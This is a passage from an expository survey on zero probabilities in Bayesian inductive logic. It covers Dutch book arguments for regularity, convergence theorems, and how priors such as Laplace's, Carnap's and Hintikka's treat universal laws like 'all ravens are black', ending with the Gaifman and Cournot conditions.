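4. *Irrationality.* Refusing to sell is never worse than selling and is better if φ is true. Rational degrees of belief do not make an option acceptable when another option dominates it in this way.

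It follows that a rational reasoner gives φ a positive probability. Kemeny proved the converse, that a probability without avoidable zeros is strictly coherent. This is because the sentences in any finite set of bets divide the possibilities into finitely many satisfiable cases, each with positive probability. If the bets lost money in one case and made money in none, their expected gain would be negative, but bets at fair prices have an expected gain of zero.

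A reasoner can be open to such a loss without explicitly giving any sentence zero. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) considers someone who has degrees of belief in only two sentences, A and A ∧ B, and gives each 1/2. By additivity, A ∧ ¬B must get zero. This person would accept £5 for a bet that pays £10 if A is true, and pay £5 for one that pays £10 if A and B are both true. The two bets cancel out unless A is true and B is false, in which case the person loses £10. The post proves that such a set of bets exists whenever a person's degrees of belief cannot be extended to a probability free of avoidable zeros.

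The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Earman replies that the seller has no reason to worry, because the seller thinks the probability of losing is zero. An ordinary Dutch book makes the bettor lose in every case that their own beliefs allow, but this seller loses only in a case they have given probability zero. The premise therefore assumes that a possibility can matter to a rational choice even when the chooser gives it probability zero, and a defender of the zero would deny that. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), Alan Hájek goes further and rejects strict coherence.

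The seller could also keep the zero and change the decision rule. Selling the free bet and refusing it have the same expected value, so the seller can refuse it by adopting a tie-breaking rule against any option that might do worse than the alternative and cannot do better. But if the buyer offers a penny, there is no longer a tie. The seller expects to gain a penny and will accept, even if the seller must pay out a million pounds when φ is true. Premise 4 doesn't rule out this sale, although it is much more dangerous than the free bet, because the seller gains if φ is false.

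In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang finds a gap in premise 3. The reasoner can lose only if φ could be true while the reasoner holds the bet, which is a stronger condition than that φ could be true. For example, I risk nothing by being certain that I exist, because if I didn't exist, I couldn't lose a bet on it. Tang concludes that the argument supports at most a weaker principle, which forbids certainty in a sentence only if one could be certain of it and wrong. The two principles differ only for sentences about the reasoner. They give the same result for sentences about ravens, because no raven's colour depends on what the reasoner believes.

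Premise 3 faces a more damaging problem when nobody can settle the bet. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, in *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, represent states of information to work out which sentences a bettor could ever find out about. They prove that if no reachable state of information decides a sentence, the only coherent price for a bet on it is zero, because the bet never pays out and anyone who pays more is certain to lose the money. They also give the example of an electron whose position or energy one can learn, but not both. A conjunction about position and energy may turn out false, but nobody can verify it, so its price must also be zero.

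"All ravens are black" is in much the same position if there are infinitely many ravens. One white raven refutes it, but no finite number of black ones verifies it. A bet that pays only on verification therefore never pays, and selling it for nothing carries no risk. If degrees of belief had to equal safe betting prices, the argument would lead to a probability of zero for the universal laws that non-dogmatism is supposed to keep above zero. It is more reasonable to conclude that belief and betting price differ for such sentences, so premise 1 fails for them.

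Premise 1 is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can decline to bet, and that incoherent odds that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain if the bets are reversed. Similarly, a reasoner who gives φ probability zero would give away a bet on φ, but would also accept one for nothing, which could win money but could not lose any. The betting argument is therefore a weaker basis for non-dogmatism than the inability to learn, which follows from the rules of updating without any assumption about bets.

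### What convergence theorems guarantee

A positive prior makes learning possible but may not make it likely. Gaifman and Snir's theorem on the merging of compatible priors, described in the previous section, also covers convergence to the truth. The reasoner again learns, one by one, the truth values of sentences that tell any two worlds apart, such as B(1), B(2), B(3) and so on when every raven has a name. With probability 1, the posterior of every sentence in the language then tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false.

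This includes hypotheses that no finite amount of evidence could prove or refute. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) discusses the hypothesis that, in a sequence of 0s and 1s, the proportion of 1s stays above one half from some point on. After n observations, the posterior of a hypothesis is the weighted share of the remaining worlds in which it is true. Further observations eventually exclude any given world other than the actual one. A theorem of Joseph Doob ensures that the share tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of worlds with probability 0.

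Merging works because reweighting the worlds under either of two compatible priors gives the other. As evidence accumulates, the weighting factor becomes nearly constant over almost all the remaining probability, and conditioning cancels a constant factor. The two posteriors can merge without settling down. If the ravens alternate between black and white, both reasoners' forecasts for the next raven may swing between values near 0 and near 1 indefinitely, but the two forecasts will stay close to each other.

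Gaifman and Snir extend the theorem to reasoners who choose each test based on earlier results, which includes taking random samples. If the question is narrower, the tests only need to separate worlds where the answer differs. For example, someone who wants to know what proportion of ravens are black doesn't have to examine all of them.

The theorem supports conditioning less strongly than it seems to, because the probability 1 is again the reasoner's own. Suppose μ(ψ) = 0 and ψ is in fact true. The posterior of ψ stays at 0 forever, so convergence fails, as it does in every world where ψ is true. The theorem still holds, because all these worlds together have probability 0 under μ. It holds trivially for an extreme dogmatist who puts all the weight on a single world, since they are already certain that they have the truth.

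A positive prior improves the guarantee. If μ(ψ) > 0, the exceptional worlds still have probability 0 conditional on ψ, so the reasoner can say, "If ψ is true, I am certain to become convinced of it in the long run." A reasoner who starts with μ(ψ) = 0 cannot say this. But this certainty is subjective, because the theorem rules out failure in the actual world only if that world has positive probability by itself. When there are uncountably many worlds, most must have probability 0.

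### Priors that are positive but too small

The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes, so one may object that a tiny positive prior is no better than zero for a reasoner with a finite life.

If every observation favours φ by 2 to 1, the probability of φ rises from a small prior p to even odds after about log₂(1/p) observations. For a prior of one in a million, that is 20 observations, as in the table at the start of this section. Squaring the prior, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², only doubles the number to 40. If each observation favours φ by only 1.01 to 1, a prior of one in a million needs about 1,400.

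The choice between weights of 1/(i(i+1)) and 1/2ⁱ in the previous section's list construction therefore matters, even though both avoid all the zeros. Suppose that none of the other chosen models makes the millionth sentence on the list true. Under the first scheme, its prior is about 10⁻¹², so it needs about 40 observations that each favor it 2 to 1 to reach even odds. Under the second, it needs a million such observations, which would take more than 2,700 years at one a day.

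For that reasoner and that kind of evidence, the objection is correct. Non-dogmatism guarantees only that enough evidence could change the reasoner's mind, and that evidence may not arrive in time. But a tiny prior can recover quickly, because a single observation that would be impossible if φ were false raises any positive prior to 1. Someone who gives "raven 7 is not black" a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ can correct the mistake by looking at raven 7, whereas someone who gives it zero has no posterior after seeing that it isn't black. The objection is strongest for hypotheses such as universal laws, whose support has to build up gradually.

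### Replacing the prior

A reasoner who regrets assigning a sentence probability zero could replace the prior. Scientists arguably do something like this when they take up a theory that nobody had considered.

The first cost is exposure to a Dutch book over time, at least if the reasoner plans the change in advance. Suppose φ has probability 0 and ψ has 1/2, and the reasoner intends to raise φ to 0.1 if ψ turns out true. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer three bets:

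1. Before anyone knows whether ψ is true, the reasoner sells for nothing a bet that pays £1 if φ is true, with the bet off if ψ is false.
2. At the same time, the reasoner buys for 2.5p a bet that pays 5p if ψ is true.
3. If ψ turns out true, the reasoner buys for 10p a bet that pays £1 if φ is true.

If ψ is false, the reasoner loses 2.5p. If ψ is true, the two bets on φ cancel except for the 10p price and the bet on ψ gains 2.5p, so the reasoner loses 7.5p whether or not φ is true. This follows the pattern of an argument by David Lewis and Paul Teller for updating by conditioning. Earman has doubts about the argument, and some critics regard it as merely pragmatic. It also doesn't work against a reasoner who revises the prior without having planned to, since no bookmaker could arrange the first two bets.

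A more serious problem is that nothing in the old prior determines the new one, so φ could restart at 0.1 or at 0.9. Earman observes that if all reasoners may revise their priors as they please, we no longer have any reason to expect their opinions to merge. Someone who uses convergence theorems to explain how scientists with different starting points come to agree therefore cannot also allow unrestricted changes of prior.

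### Keeping a catch-all

The reasoner might instead set aside some probability from the start for "none of the hypotheses I have considered is true". With this catch-all hypothesis, the reasoner can discover that all the others are false.

To condition on evidence, however, the reasoner needs to know how probable the evidence is if the catch-all is true. The catch-all makes no definite prediction, so the reasoner has to guess, and the catch-all's posterior probability can depend almost entirely on that guess. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.01, and the listed hypotheses together give the evidence a probability of one in a million. If the reasoner guesses that the evidence has probability 1/100 under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises to about 0.99. If the guess is 10⁻⁸, it falls to about 0.0001.

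A positive probability for the catch-all also doesn't guarantee one for everything it covers. "Some raven is not black" may have probability 0.01 while "raven 7 alone is not black" has zero. In a fixed language, the reasoner must still spread the reserved probability over every satisfiable sentence that falls under the catch-all, so the original problem remains. The catch-all is more useful when the language may grow, because it can reserve probability for hypotheses that nobody can yet express. But when someone formulates a new hypothesis, the reasoner has to decide how much of the reserve to give it, and conditioning doesn't determine the amount.

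### Taking conditional probability as primitive

Undefined posteriors arise because the usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio is not even an adequate analysis of the concept. The alternative, which Karl Popper developed, is to take μ(φ | ψ) as basic and define the unconditional probability μ(φ) as the probability of φ given a valid sentence. In the version that Earman considers, applied here to sentences, μ(· | ψ) exists for every satisfiable ψ and obeys three axioms:

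- μ(· | ψ) is a probability.
- μ(ψ | ψ) = 1.
- If φ implies χ and χ implies ψ, where χ is satisfiable, then μ(φ | ψ) = μ(φ | χ) × μ(χ | ψ).

One can build such a function from two probabilities: P, which assigns probability 1 to the sentence that all ravens are black, and ξ, which is strongly non-dogmatic. Given evidence ψ, the reasoner uses P(· | ψ) if P(ψ) > 0 and ξ(· | ψ) otherwise. A white raven has probability zero under P, so when one appears, the reasoner switches to ξ and has a well-defined posterior for every sentence.

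Popper functions define conditioning on evidence of probability zero, but they don't stop other zeros from persisting. Suppose φ has unconditional probability zero and the evidence ψ has positive unconditional probability. The third axiom gives μ(φ ∧ ψ) = μ(φ | ψ) × μ(ψ). The left-hand side is zero and μ(ψ) is not, so μ(φ | ψ) must be zero. Only evidence that itself had probability zero can raise the probability of φ. If a universal law starts at zero and all the observations that support it have positive probability, a Popper function leaves it at zero, just as the ratio formula does.

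Earman complains that the repair is also temporary. After learning ψ, the reasoner can no longer condition on every satisfiable sentence, because the function is undefined for evidence that contradicts ψ. This seems a minor problem, since the reasoner can condition on the earlier and later evidence together as long as they are consistent. A further repair is needed only if the reasoner has to retract earlier evidence.

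Earman's other complaint is harder to answer. Many Popper functions assign all the same unconditional probabilities but different probabilities after a surprise. In the two-layer example, any strongly non-dogmatic ξ would do, and P gives no reason to choose one over another. The reasoner has to pick the replacement prior before the surprise, so it can't improvise afterward, but the choice is just as unconstrained.

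## Learning universal laws from instances

A prior can give probability zero to "all ravens are black" without anyone intending it, usually because someone chose probabilities for individual ravens in a way that looks neutral. As the first section showed, the law is never more probable than B(1) ∧ … ∧ B(n), for any n. If the probabilities of these conjunctions shrink to 0 as n grows, the law has probability 0 too.

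### Independent ravens

The simplest neutral-looking prior, described earlier, treats each raven's colour as an independent toss of a fair coin. It gives every colour pattern for the first n ravens probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the next raven is black with probability 1/2 whatever came before. Hutter and colleagues discuss it under the name "naive black ravens".

Given n black ravens, the probability that the next m are also black is 2⁻ᵐ. The law "all ravens are black" implies that the next m are black for every m, so its posterior is at most 2⁻ᵐ for every m and must be 0. "Some raven is not black" therefore has probability 1 after any number of black ravens. This holds however one extends the prior to sentences with quantifiers, since the bound depends only on the probabilities of the instances.

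Hutter and colleagues report that much the same happens if one spreads the weights evenly over all quantifier-free sentences rather than only over B(1), B(2) and so on. They conclude that one has to consider quantified sentences when constructing the prior, even if one only wants to predict the next raven.

### Laplace's prior

The obvious fault in the coin prior is independence, which makes the observed ravens irrelevant to the others. Pierre-Simon Laplace's uniform prior removes it. It treats the ravens as tosses of a coin whose bias θ towards black is unknown, with all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is then the average of θⁿ over these values, which is 1/(n+1). After n black ravens, the next is black with probability

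(1/(n+2)) / (1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2).

After ten ravens, all black, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will be black. Laplace also applied the rule to sunrises. He supposed that creation was 5,000 years ago, which *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* puts at 1,826,213 days. The rule then gives a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

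A reasoner with this prior learns from experience, but the law still has probability zero, because the probability that the first n ravens are all black is 1/(n+1), which tends to 0. After n black ravens, the probability that the next m are all black is (n+1)/(n+m+1). After ten black ravens, this is about 0.52 for the next ten and 0.011 for the next thousand. The reasoner confidently expects the next raven to be black and is certain that some raven is not black. These beliefs are consistent, since the exception could be arbitrarily far down the list.

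The probability that the first n ravens are all black is the product of the successive forecasts, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1), which again comes to 1/(n+1). A product of forecasts strictly between 0 and 1 stays above some positive number exactly when the amounts by which they fall short of 1 have a finite sum. Laplace's forecasts fall short by 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these amounts grows without limit, so the law gets probability zero. To give the law a positive probability, a reasoner has to become confident about the next raven faster than this.

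### Carnap's systems

Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) built a system with the same result. Its languages have quantifiers, so they can state laws, although Gaifman and Snir describe Carnap's languages as having none. Carnap first defines probabilities for a population of N individuals and then lets N grow to infinity.

A state-description specifies which properties each individual has. A structure-description specifies only how many individuals have each combination of properties. Giving equal weight to all state-descriptions amounts to the fair-coin prior. Carnap thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had this measure in mind in the *Tractatus*, and rejected it because it would never let past experience influence expectations. He instead gave equal weight to all structure-descriptions and divided each one's share equally among its state-descriptions. For two ravens and the single predicate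 B, the two schemes give these weights:

| Pattern | Equal weight on state-descriptions | Equal weight on structure-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Both black | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only raven 1 black | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only raven 2 black | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Neither black | 1/4 | 1/3 |

In the last column B(1) has probability 1/2, and learning it raises B(2) from 1/2 to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, just as Laplace's rule does.

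Carnap's rule differs from Laplace's when there is more than one predicate. If each object is either a raven or not, and either black or not, there are four kinds of object, and Carnap gives each kind probability 1/4 before any observation. Laplace's rule, applied to every property, would give each kind probability 1/2, but the four probabilities must sum to 1 because every object is of exactly one kind. In general, if a property covers w of the k kinds, and s₁ of the s observed objects have it, Carnap's probability that the next object has it is (s₁ + w)/(s + k).

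If B is the only predicate and s ravens from a population of N have been observed, all black, Carnap's probability for the law that all N are black is (s+1)/(N+1). After ten black ravens, this is 0.11 for a population of 100 and 0.0011 for a population of 10,000. The zero for an infinite population is the limit of these small values, so insisting that there are only finitely many ravens hardly helps. The law reaches even odds only once someone has examined about half the population. Carnap also found that in the infinite language every sentence with quantifiers but no names gets probability 0 or 1, and "Some raven is not black" gets 1.

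Carnap knew that this would look odd, since scientists often speak of well-confirmed laws. He replied that they are really talking about instances. An engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable is betting that this bridge, or perhaps every bridge built in the next thousand years, will conform to it, not that the law holds without exception throughout space and time. Carnap therefore measured the reliability of a law by its *instance confirmation*, the probability that a new individual will conform to it. For the ravens this is (n+1)/(n+2), which tends to 1 and does not depend on the size of the population. On this view one can reason directly from observed swans to the next swan without first inferring that all swans are white. Laws are still useful for finding such predictions, and if two incompatible laws both have probability zero, one can prefer the one with the higher instance confirmation.

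The reply works for the next raven, but less well for the engineer, who needs a prediction about many bridges. Under Laplace's prior, being 90% sure that the next m cases will all conform requires about 9m observed successes, so that much confidence about a thousand years of bridges needs a record of about nine thousand years. Instance confirmation also cannot stand in for belief in the law, because it measures how reliable a generalisation is, and a false generalisation can be very reliable. Suppose we have observed a thousand ravens and one was white. The law that all ravens are black is then certainly false, yet its instance confirmation is 1 − 2/1002, or 0.998, which is higher than the 0.917 it would have after ten black ravens and no exceptions.

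Carnap admitted that nothing in the definition of his measure justified choosing it, and he thought that only its consequences could. One consequence is certainty that every simple law has an exception somewhere. By Carnap's test, this counts against the measure unless every simple law does have an exception.

### Popper's defence of the zero

Popper argued that every universal law that is not a tautology has probability zero in an infinite universe, both before and after the evidence. He held that, without evidence, the only reasonable course is to treat the instances of a law as independent. Letting one black raven raise the probability of another assumes a connection between them that is not a truth of logic. If the instances are independent and each has the same probability below 1, their joint probability approaches 0 as their number grows. Popper added that the result does not require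 independence, because Laplace's distribution, which drops it, still gives the first n instances a joint probability of only 1/(n+1), which also approaches 0.

Popper also saw no problem with giving universal laws probability zero. A theory that rules out more is more informative and easier to test, but also less probable, and scientists have generally preferred the more informative theory. On his account, they should look for *corroboration*, a measure of how well a theory has stood up to severe attempts to refute it. Corroboration does not obey the probability axioms, so a law's corroboration can increase while its probability stays at zero.

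*Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* argues that two of the three assumptions behind Popper's main argument are open to challenge. Independence is the easiest to challenge. A reasoner who adopts the fair-coin prior is certain, before seeing any ravens, that some ravens are not black and that in the long run half of them are. Logic supports these substantial claims about the world no better than it supports a connection between ravens. Giving the law a positive probability leaves such a connection possible without assuming that it exists. Popper's observation about Laplace's distribution shows that two particular priors give the law zero probability, not that every reasonable prior must.

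The appeal to corroboration justifies giving a universal law probability zero only if probabilities do not represent degrees of belief. If they do, the zero has all the problems described in the previous section, however well corroborated the law is.

### Giving the law some weight

The direct repair is to reserve part of the prior for the law. Put half the weight on the world in which all ravens are black and half on the fair coin. The law has probability 1/2, and the probability that the first n ravens are black is 1/2 + (1/2) × 2⁻ⁿ. After n black ravens, the law's probability is therefore

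(1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) × 2⁻ⁿ) = 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is 1024/1025, or about 0.999. Forecasts for the next raven improve as well:

| Black ravens seen | Fair coin: next is black | Laplace: next is black | Half law, half coin: next is black | Half law, half coin: all are black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
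| 10 | 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |

Under the fair coin and under Laplace's prior, "all are black" would be 0 in every row.

How fast the law gains probability depends on the competing hypothesis. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* considers the same repair with Laplace's prior in place of the coin. The law's probability after n black ravens is then only (n+1)/(n+2), or 11/12 for n = 10, because the competing hypothesis also comes to predict black ravens. If the law instead starts with a probability of one in a million, it reaches even odds against the coin after about 20 black ravens, as in the previous section's table, but needs almost a million against Laplace's prior.

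Even so, the doubt about the next raven falls much faster than under Laplace's prior alone, as 1/(n+2)² rather than 1/(n+2). These doubts have a finite sum, about 0.64. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves that if a prior gives weight w to a world that fixes every observation, and that world is the actual one, the doubts about all the observations add up to at most ln(1/w), whatever the rest of the prior looks like. If p is the probability forecast for what is then observed, the doubt 1 − p is never more than −ln p. The sum of −ln p over all the forecasts is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, and that probability is at least w. The bound is 0.69 when w is 1/2, and only 13.8 when w is one in a million.

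*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* also mentions that one can keep the uniform prior by replacing strict laws with softer hypotheses, such as "at least 99% of ravens are black". Under Laplace's prior, this hypothesis has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ after n black ravens, which passes 0.95 at about n = 300. That is enough for many practical purposes, but the softer hypothesis allows infinitely many exceptions, and the strict law still has probability zero. The plain raven language also has no sentence for the softer hypothesis, because it cannot express proportions.

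### Hintikka's alternative

In the 1960s the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka turned this repair into a general method. He first divided the weight according to which kinds of individuals exist, whereas Carnap had first divided it according to how many individuals there are of each kind. A *constituent* is a complete description of which kinds exist and which do not. With B as the only predicate, there are three constituents: all ravens are black, none are, or there are some of each. A law is a claim that certain kinds do not exist, so it holds in some constituents and fails in others. If every constituent has a positive probability, the law does too.

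Suppose each of the three constituents gets probability 1/3, and within "some of each" the probabilities follow Laplace's prior. The first black raven eliminates "none are black", leaving the law and "some of each". These two started with equal weights, so the law's probability after n black ravens is again (n+1)/(n+2). With the two predicates "raven" and "black" there are four kinds of object and 15 constituents, one for each non-empty selection of kinds. Seven of them contain no non-black ravens, so equal weights would give "all ravens are black" an initial probability of 7/15.

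Equal weights are only one option. Hintikka introduced a parameter α that determines how strongly the prior favours constituents with many kinds. In the one-predicate case, with Laplace's prior as above, "some of each" gets α + 1 times the weight of the law, and after n black ravens the law has probability

(n+1)/(n+α+2).

This equals 1/2 when n = α, so α is the number of black ravens the reasoner needs to see before giving the law even odds. With α = 0, the constituents have equal weights. As α grows, the law's probability approaches Carnap's value of zero for any fixed amount of evidence.

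Carnap's result thus comes from an extreme choice of α, which no finite amount of evidence can overcome. Hintikka's systems don't determine what α should be, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer 10 to 10,000. But reasoners who choose different finite values will come to agree if they keep observing only black ravens, while a reasoner who follows Carnap will never agree with them.

Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, stays closer to Carnap, keeping the finite domains but adding a rule that corrects the inductive method itself as evidence comes in. An infinite run of uniform evidence then has a positive limit probability, and universal generalisations can have positive priors and posteriors even in countably infinite domains.

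### Continuous priors and lists of hypotheses

Laplace's prior gives "all ravens are black" zero probability because the law corresponds to the single value θ = 1, and a single point in a continuous range has no length. The same problem arises with more predicates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers the proportions of the four kinds of object obtained from "raven" and "black". The law holds when the proportion of non-black ravens is zero. The combinations of proportions that meet this condition form a boundary of the range and have no volume, so every prior that spreads its weight as a density over the range gives them zero probability.

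A prior over a countable list of hypotheses can avoid this problem by giving every hypothesis positive weight. The treatise uses Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can specify, and more weight to those with shorter programs. "There are no non-black ravens" therefore starts with a positive probability, as does essentially any other reasonable set of proportions.

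The half-law, half-coin prior gives positive probability to "all ravens are black" but zero to most other laws. Suppose raven 1 is white and the next thousand are black. The white raven refutes the law, leaving only the coin, so the probability that the next raven is black stays at 1/2 even after the thousand black ravens. "All ravens except raven 1 are black" fits every observation, but it started at zero and so cannot gain probability. To be able to learn any law that might be true, a reasoner has to give each one positive probability in advance.

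### When belief in a law tends to 1

In these examples, giving the law a positive prior was enough to bring belief in it close to certainty. That is because each world had only numbered ravens in it. In general there is a second requirement, the Gaifman condition, which the first section described for worlds where every object has a name. To state it exactly, let t₁, t₂, t₃, … be a list of all the closed terms. A probability μ satisfies the condition if, for every formula φ(x) with x as its only free variable,

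μ(∀x φ(x)) = lim μ(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)) as n → ∞.

Gaifman and Snir state the condition for "there is". They require the probability of ∃x φ(x) to be the least upper bound of the probabilities that at least one object in a finite list satisfies φ, taken over all finite lists of named objects. This is equivalent to the version for "all", because "all x are φ" is the negation of "some x is not φ". The order in which the terms are listed makes no difference, since every finite set of terms is eventually included. Where several terms must name the same object, as "8" and "3 + 5" do in arithmetic, only one of them has to be listed.

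Hutter and colleagues prove exactly when belief in a law tends to 1 as its instances come in. Write a for the prior probability of the law ∀x φ(x), and cₙ for the probability that its first n instances are all true. Then:

*Belief in the law, given its first n instances, tends to 1 if and only if a > 0 and cₙ tends to a.*

The proof takes only a few lines. The law implies its instances, so the conjunction of the law with its first n instances is equivalent to the law itself. By the definition of conditional probability, belief in the law after n instances is therefore a/cₙ. As n grows, cₙ never increases, because each conjunction implies the one before, and it never falls below a, because the law implies them all. So cₙ tends to some limit c that is at least a. There are three cases:

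- If a = 0, then a/cₙ is 0 wherever it is defined, and belief in the law stays at 0.
- If a > 0 and c = a, then a/cₙ tends to a/a = 1.
- If a > 0 and c > a, then a/cₙ tends to a/c, which is less than 1.

The Gaifman condition guarantees c = a for every law, but for a single law, the theorem requires this equality only for that law's instances. Hutter and colleagues also prove a version that covers many laws at once. The next section discusses that version and separating models.

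### A positive prior that is not enough

The last of the three cases occurs when a reasoner takes seriously the possibility of a raven that has no name. Suppose the prior consists of

- 0.4 on the world in which all ravens are black,
- 0.1 on a world in which every named raven is black but an unnamed one is not, and
- 0.5 on the fair coin.

The law is true only in the first world, apart from the coin's share, which contributes nothing, so its prior is 0.4. The first n named ravens are all black in both of the first two worlds, and under the coin with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Belief in the law after n black ravens is therefore

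0.4 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ).

The probability that all ravens are black rises from 0.4 to 0.533 after one black raven and 0.799 after ten, and it tends to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to the world with the unnamed exception. Black ravens are evidence against the coin, but observing them is certain in both of the other worlds, so the ratio between the probabilities of those two worlds stays at 4 to 1.

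Here are the four main priors side by side:

| Prior | Limit of the instances' joint probability | Prior of the law | Limit of belief in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half law, half coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 / 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The priors in the last two rows differ only in whether an unnamed raven might violate the law, so they give the same probability to every quantifier-free sentence. Two reasoners who held them would make the same forecasts about every numbered raven and accept the same bets on any finite number of them. But one would become certain of the law, while the other's probability for it would stop at 0.8. The probabilities of the instances only set an upper limit on the law's probability, in this case 0.5. The axioms allow any value from 0 up to that limit, and the Gaifman condition requires the probability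 to equal it.

In the extreme case, all the probability is on a world where the law has a nameless exception, like the one in the first section. Each instance then has probability 1, but the law has probability 0. Hutter and colleagues build such a world by adding nameless "non-standard" numbers to the natural numbers.

Whether stopping at 0.8 is a mistake depends on what the reasoner has reason to believe about the domain. If every raven has a number, the reasoner was wrong to assign the 0.1. If some ravens may have no number, the remaining doubt is reasonable, since nobody has examined those ravens. Observing more numbered ravens cannot remove this doubt, because every quantifier-free sentence about them has the same truth value in the two remaining worlds. Only evidence with a quantifier, such as "some raven is not black", could distinguish those worlds.

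## Separating models and the weaker Cournot condition

A reasoner who adopts the Gaifman condition gives probability zero to worlds where the only exceptions to a law are unnamed objects. Some satisfiable sentences can be true only if an unnamed object exists, and this reasoner has to give them probability zero, which strong non-dogmatism forbids. Hutter and colleagues resolve the conflict by weakening non-dogmatism so that a prior has to give positive probability only to sentences with a separating model.

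### Separating interpretations

Hutter and colleagues call an interpretation separating if any two functions or properties that the language can express, and that differ at all, differ on some object that a closed term names. In first-order logic this comes down to a simpler requirement for every formula φ(x) with x as its only free variable:

*If "some x is φ" is true, then φ(t) is true for some closed term t.*

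Every true existential sentence must therefore have a named witness. This follows from the original definition by comparing φ with a property that nothing has, such as x ≠ x. If something has φ, the two properties differ, so they differ on a named object, and that object has φ. Conversely, if φ and ψ differ, then "some x has exactly one of the properties φ and ψ" is true, and its named witness is an object on which they differ. For two functions f and g, the same argument uses "some x has f(x) ≠ g(x)".

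The first section described three interpretations of the raven language. The one where all ravens are black and the one where raven 7 is the only exception are both separating, because every object in them has a name. The one with a nameless exception is not separating, because "some raven is not black" is true in it but has no named witness.

An interpretation can contain a nameless object and still be separating. It fails to be separating only if some formula is true of a nameless object and of no named one. Suppose the numbered ravens are all black and one further raven, which has no number, is black too. Any formula true of the nameless raven mentions only finitely many numbers, so there is a raven k whose number it doesn't mention. Swapping raven k with the nameless raven changes nothing the formula depends on, so the formula is true of raven k as well, and the interpretation is separating.

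### A sentence that needs a nameless object

The simplest example from Hutter and colleagues uses an alphabet with one constant, a, and one predicate, p. Let σ be the sentence

p(a) ∧ ∃x ¬p(x),

or "a is p, and something is not p". It is satisfiable, since it is true in a domain of two objects where a names the first and p holds only of the first. But in every model of σ, the object that is not p must be different from the one that a names, and a is the only closed term. That object therefore has no name, and σ has no separating model.

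Every probability on this alphabet that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives σ zero:

1. The only instance of ∀x p(x) is p(a), so the Gaifman condition requires μ(∀x p(x)) = μ(p(a)).
2. If a is p, then either everything is p or σ is true, but not both, so μ(p(a)) = μ(∀x p(x)) + μ(σ).
3. Hence μ(σ) = 0.

Strong non-dogmatism requires μ(σ) > 0, so no probability on this alphabet can satisfy both conditions. The Gaifman condition also makes the reasoner certain that only one object exists. The only instance of "everything is identical to a" is a = a, which is valid, so the general sentence must have probability 1.

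Hutter and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a different example. They put half the weight on a non-separating interpretation and spread the other half over models of all the satisfiable sentences. The result is strongly non-dogmatic and violates the Gaifman condition. But a single such probability doesn't prove that the two conditions conflict, because another might satisfy both. One can build the same example in the raven language, where some priors satisfy both conditions, as shown below. The argument about σ does prove a conflict, since it applies to every probability on its alphabet.

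The same reasoning extends to any countable alphabet. For each formula φ(x), consider the interpretations in which "some x is φ" is true but φ(t) is false for every closed term t. Their total weight is

μ(∃x φ(x)) − lim μ(φ(t₁) ∨ … ∨ φ(tₙ)) as n → ∞,

and the Gaifman condition requires this difference to be 0 for every φ. An interpretation is non-separating exactly when it belongs to one of these sets. There are only countably many formulas, so by countable additivity the Gaifman condition holds if and only if the non-separating interpretations have total weight 0. Hutter and colleagues prove this equivalence. It follows that the Gaifman condition gives zero to every sentence without a separating model.

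### The Cournot condition

A probability μ satisfies the Cournot condition if μ(φ) > 0 for every sentence φ that has a separating model. It compares with strong non-dogmatism as follows:

| | Strong non-dogmatism | Cournot condition |
|---|---|---|
| Must get positive probability | All satisfiable sentences | All sentences with a separating model |
| May get zero | Only unsatisfiable sentences | Also satisfiable sentences with no separating model |
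| Compatible with the Gaifman condition? | Only if every satisfiable sentence has a separating model | Yes, if the alphabet provides at least one closed term |

Neither the Cournot condition nor the Gaifman condition implies the other. The fair-coin prior for numbered ravens satisfies the Gaifman condition because every raven in its worlds has a name. It violates the Cournot condition because "all ravens are black" has a separating model but gets probability zero. The example above, which puts half the weight on a non-separating interpretation, satisfies the Cournot condition but violates the Gaifman condition.

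To prove that one probability can satisfy both, Hutter and colleagues reuse their list construction for strongly non-dogmatic priors, but list only the sentences that have a separating model, χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, …, and choose a separating model for each. The Cournot condition holds because μ(χᵢ) is again at least 1/(i(i+1)). The Gaifman condition holds because μ puts all its weight on separating interpretations. In such an interpretation, a law is true exactly when all its instances are, so by countable additivity the probability of the law is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true.

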